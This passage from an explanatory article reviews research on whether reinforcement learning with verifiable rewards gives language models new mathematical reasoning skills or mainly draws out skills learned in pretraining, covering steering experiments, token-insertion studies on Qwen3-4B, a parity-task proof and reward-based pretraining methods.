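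The method uses no information about which answers are correct, so its success means the base models' likelier answers were also more often right. This is good evidence for elicitation, but not for reasoning in particular, because a memorised solution is also likely. Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one of the models Karan and Du used, shows signs of having memorised many MATH-500 problems.

### Steering a base model

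Other experiments act on the model's internal activity. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) studied nine pairs of a base model and a "thinking" model, which is trained to write long chains of thought. Four of the thinking models were trained with reinforcement learning, four with distillation, and one with both.

For each thinking model, the researchers grouped the sentences of its reasoning into 5 to 15 categories based on the internal activity behind them. These categories correspond to kinds of step, such as checking a result, going back or setting a subgoal. For each category, they found a direction that made the base model take that kind of step when added to its activity. They then ran both models on the same text. When both predicted the same next token, the researchers kept it. When the predictions differed, they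 used the thinking model's activity to choose a category, and the base model produced the token with that category's direction added to its activity.

In the version published in 2026, steering closed about 76 percent of the gap between the base models and the models trained by reinforcement learning, averaged over GSM8K, MATH-500 and a further set of MATH problems. It affected only about 5 to 12 percent of tokens. For the largest of these models, with 32 billion weights, steering raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K from 69.5 to 95.5 percent, compared with 97.2 percent for the model trained by reinforcement learning. On MATH-500, accuracy rose from 61.1 to 81.8 percent, compared with 95.8 percent for the trained model. For distilled models, steering closed only about 11 percent of the gap. That figure matches the published scores only if it includes the mixed model.

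Venhoff and colleagues infer that reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use steps it can already perform, while distillation teaches new ones. The choice of step mattered, since recovery fell to between 20 and 28 percent when they picked the category at random. But the thinking model was running the whole time, and it determined where to intervene and what kind of step to take. Knowing when to doubt a result is a large part of being good at mathematics, so it's debatable whether a model that lacks this ability "already knows how to reason". The researchers also acknowledge that the figure for distilled models might be low because they failed to find the right directions.

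*Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) partly supports this conclusion. A base model and a reasoning model both represented something related to backtracking, or going back to reconsider, but only the reasoning model used it to backtrack. Adding a direction derived from the base model's activations made the reasoning model backtrack, but not the base model.

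Some of the apparent gains from RLVR may also come from how researchers test base models. In Yue and colleagues' study, RLVR raised the average MATH-500 score of the base model Qwen2.5-7B from 34.5 percent to about 75 percent. Venhoff and colleagues gave the same base model 63.9 percent, using a different prompt, grader and way of choosing tokens. Much of the rise in the first study could therefore come from learning to respond to a particular prompt.

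### Reliable steps and longer problems

The argument that reinforcement learning adds new abilities starts from how errors compound over several steps. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a problem with five independent steps. If training raises a model's accuracy on each step from 30 to 70 percent, its chance of solving the whole problem rises from 0.3⁵, or about 0.24 percent, to 0.7⁵, or about 17 percent. The model has learned no new kind of step, but it can now sometimes solve a problem it almost always failed before.

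To test this, the researchers generated problems in four artificial algebra systems that are unlikely to have appeared in a model's training text. In one, each element is three letters that stand for numbers from 0 to 25, and combining two elements means adding the letters in each position, wrapping from Z back to A. For example, A, C, Z combined with B, B, C gives B, D, B. The researchers used RLVR only on problems with one operation, then tested the models on problems with two to five.

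After reinforcement learning, a model solved 22.6 percent of the problems that it had never solved in 128 earlier attempts, succeeding on each at least one time in eight. Its average success rate on these was about 60 percent. Across models, accuracy on whole problems correlated with the product of the accuracies on the individual steps, with correlations between 0.69 and 0.96. Training also made some models, particularly Llama and Gemma, worse at some single operations that they had already mastered.

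Wang and colleagues think pass@k has misled others because it averages over problems. A fall in pass@k at large k can mean that the model now solves some problems almost every time and others almost never, as in the two-problem example above. They would count a problem as within a model's ability only if the model solves it in at least one attempt in eight, so a single success in hundreds of attempts wouldn't qualify.

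The dispute is therefore partly about what it means to have an ability. A model with a success rate of 0.24 percent would solve the problem at least once in 1,024 attempts about 92 percent of the time. Yue and colleagues would say that the model had the ability before reinforcement learning, while Wang and colleagues would say that it gained the ability during it. Wang's description is more useful to someone who needs a right answer and can't check 1,024 attempts. Yue's is a more accurate account of what the model learned from prediction, provided that its successes weren't guesses.

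The experiment is better evidence about RLVR than about pretraining, because nearly all of the models had already had instruction training. Answers also counted as correct only if the final boxed result matched exactly, so part of the improvement may have come from learning the format. But this doesn't change the central finding that practice on short problems carried over to longer ones that training had never rewarded.

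### What changed in Qwen3-4B

These studies used different models and tests, so their explanations are hard to compare. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested several of the explanations on one model. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, without any instruction training first, and measured how much of the improvement they could reproduce by changing how the base model generates text. They used the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025 as the test, with 16 attempts at each and a limit of 8,192 tokens. They removed problems from the 2022 and 2023 exams from the RLVR training set, but those problems may still be in Qwen's pretraining text.

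| Method | Pass@1 (percent) | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.00 | – |
| Sharpening at selected positions | 9.84 | none |
| Opening with "Alright" | 13.23 | 35 percent |
| Opening with "Alright", base model's top token where the models disagree | 14.74 | 51 percent |
| RLVR model's top token where the models disagree | 18.44 | 90.5 percent |
| RLVR model | 19.32 | 100 percent |

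Karan and Du's sharpening method recovered none of the gain on these problems. The version in the table applied sharpening only at positions where RLVR was likely to have changed the probabilities most. The researchers also ran the original version on the 2024 and 2025 problems, where it did no better than always taking the base model's most likely token. On the easier MATH-500, it recovered between 18 and 27 percent of the gain for three models. Karan and Du also found that sharpening helps, but they reported a much larger effect.

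The sampler may account for some of the failure on AIME. The share of responses that ended in repetition rose from 6.7 to 13.1 percent, and the share without a final answer rose from 12.2 to 22.4 percent. Once a model starts repeating itself, further repetition usually becomes very probable, so a method that favors high probability can get stuck there. Another sampler or a higher limit might do better. Still, the most probable solutions to a hard problem may not be correct, and the result suggests that RLVR did more than make this base model's most probable responses even more probable.

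Zhang and colleagues next ran both models at every step. When the two models had the same most likely next token, the researchers sampled from the base model as usual. When those tokens differed, they inserted the RLVR model's choice. These insertions, at about 4 percent of positions, recovered 90.5 percent of the gain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 77 to 109 percent.

The responses averaged 6,217 tokens, so four percent amounts to about 250 tokens chosen by the RLVR model in each response. These tokens were also inserted where the choice could matter most. Many of the tokens in a solution, such as the rest of a word or the second half of a formula, are nearly certain, and any competent model would write them. Each inserted token also becomes part of the text from which the base model continues. By itself, the base model wrote 3,248 tokens on average. With the inserted tokens,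 its responses were almost as long as the RLVR model's, which averaged 6,504.

The first of these choices was always the word "Alright", which began all 1,920 combined responses. The RLVR model's own responses begin with "Alright, I have this problem". When the researchers made the base model start with "Alright" and write the rest by itself, its accuracy rose from 10.00 to 13.23 percent. The word presumably makes a long, careful solution more likely to follow, as "Let's think step by step" did for earlier models.

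The 35 percent figure is rough. Forcing "Alright, I" gave a score of only 11.61 percent, which would be 17 percent of the gain, and the base model's score varied between about 8.2 and 10.3 percent from run to run. After the same opening, the RLVR model's later choices added another 5.2 percentage points. Using the base model's most likely token at the points of disagreement instead added only 1.5 points, so most of the benefit came from which tokens the RLVR model chose.

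These choices involve more than pausing to check. In a sample of successful combined responses, about three quarters of the replacements that changed the text were ordinary changes of wording. The RLVR model did write "Wait" more often, about 5.7 times per response compared with 0.3 for the base model. But when the researchers forced the base model to write "Wait" at places where it tended to start a new section after a formula, accuracy fell to 4.48 percent. When they instead inserted the word whenever it was among the five most likely tokens, all 282 responses with six or more insertions were wrong. The RLVR model had learned something about which word to write at which point, and no simple rule reproduced it.

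The study also complicates the evidence from pass@k. With 256 attempts, the base model solved 61.6 percent of the problems and the RLVR model 61.4 percent, as Yue and colleagues would predict, but the combination solved 67.5 percent. Its lead over the RLVR model was statistically significant, while its lead over the base model narrowly missed significance. RLVR had therefore taught the model some useful choices whose value didn't show in its own pass@256, probably because the model had also lost variety. Zhang and colleagues don't claim that the base model could never have found these solutions. They graded only final answers, so lucky guesses may have raised all three scores. Luck may have helped the base model most, since the base model gave an average of 9.4 different answers in 16 attempts, compared with 8.0 for the RLVR model.

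### Why reward can work where prediction stalls

In *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025) studied a case simple enough to prove what each training stage contributes. The task is to find the parity of a list of +1s and −1s, which is the product of all the numbers. For +1, −1, −1, +1, −1, the answer is −1. A share p of the training texts shows the running product after each number, here +1, −1, +1, +1, −1, and the rest give only the answer.

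Learning from the texts with steps is easy, because each step only multiplies the previous result by one number. Finding the product of a long list in a single step is extremely hard to learn, so a model that answers at once does no better than guessing. A model trained to predict the texts writes out the steps as often as they do, with probability p. If one samples its answers, its accuracy is therefore

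p + (1 − p)/2

With p = 0.1, this is 55 percent. The model has learned a method that always works, but it uses it only a tenth of the time because the training text used it that often.

The model can look even less capable if it always picks the most likely token. Texts with steps begin with the first number, and texts without steps give only the final answer, which equals the first number half the time. After the first number, a text with steps continues and a text without them stops. If p is the share of texts with steps, the probability of continuing is 2p/(1 + p), which is less than one half whenever p is below 1/3. With p = 0.1, it is 18 percent. Below that threshold of 1/3, a model that always picks the more likely option stops after the first number every time, so its accuracy is 50 percent.

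Reinforcement learning increases the share of answers that write out the steps. Suppose the algorithm keeps only the model's correct answers and trains on them. It keeps all the answers with steps but only half of those without, so the odds of writing out the steps double with each round. They start at 1 to 9 and rise to 2 to 9, 4 to 9 and then 8 to 9. After the third round, 47 percent of the answers include the steps, which is above the threshold of one third. The model now writes out the steps even when it always takes the most likely token, and it gets every problem right.

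The proof concerns a chain of simple linear predictors, but small transformers behaved in much the same way. When the lists had 50 numbers and a quarter of the texts showed the steps, a model trained only on prediction was still at chance accuracy after more than ten million examples, when the researchers took the most likely token each time. A brief period of reinforcement learning raised accuracy to 100 percent. Accuracy jumped similarly when models multiplied two five-digit numbers. With seven-digit numbers and steps in only a tenth of the texts, the model had not learned the stepwise method at all from prediction, and reinforcement learning failed.

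In this setting, the model learns the whole method from prediction, and reward trains it to use that method regularly. The result also explains why responses get longer during RLVR even though length itself isn't rewarded. But it assumes that the training text contains complete and correct demonstrations, so it doesn't cover a problem whose solution nobody has written down, where the model would have to combine steps from several places, as in the experiment by Wang and colleagues.

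### Rewards during pretraining

Reinforcement pre-training (RPT), which Microsoft researchers proposed in 2025, blurs the line between pretraining and reinforcement learning by using ordinary text as a source of rewards. The model writes a chain of thought before it predicts the next token of a document, and it gets a reward if the prediction matches the actual token. A worked solution that skips from an equation to its result can therefore train the model to fill in the missing steps, because the model gets the reward only if its chain of thought leads to the printed result.

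RLP, a method from researchers at Nvidia, gives credit for smaller improvements. Its reward is

log p(next token | text, thought) − log p(next token | text)

Suppose a document says "48 plus 76 is 124", and a model would give 124 a probability of 0.1 without thinking. If it first writes that 8 and 6 make 14 and that it has to carry 1, it might give 124 a probability of 0.9. The reward is the log of the ratio of these probabilities, which is log 9, or about 2.2 nats. A thought that doesn't change the probability gets no reward, and one that lowers it gets a negative reward. Calculating the reward doesn't require a separate program to check the answer.

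Both methods share a weakness with plain prediction: training on a text with a wrong sum rewards a chain of thought that arrives at the wrong result. They also need far more computation per token, because the model must write a thought before each prediction. Neither replaces ordinary pretraining, since in the published experiments both started from models that had already learned to predict text.

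### Mathematics in late 2026

In July 2025, the institute Epoch AI launched Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a set of research-level math problems, and the best model scored about 5 percent. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent in September 2026 on a corrected set of 43 problems. It then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared that it could no longer use the test to tell the best models apart. In October, OpenAI published 722 math manuscripts written by an unreleased model. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026) reports that many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a program check each step. OpenAI warned that results without such proofs could contain errors.

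If new results of this kind hold up, the model can't have memorised them. But they are limited evidence of what pretraining contributed, because these systems have had extensive further training and can reason at great length before they answer. To find out, one would need to give the base model the same problems, with a suitable prompt and many attempts, and read its solutions. Even correct solutions would be hard to interpret if the pretraining text included reasoning written by earlier models trained with RLVR.

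The open experiments can't fill this gap because they are much smaller. Their models had at most 32 billion weights, and the reported lengths of reinforcement learning ranged from 100 to 832 steps. Yue and colleagues leave open whether training on a larger scale would eventually make a model outperform its base model at every k.
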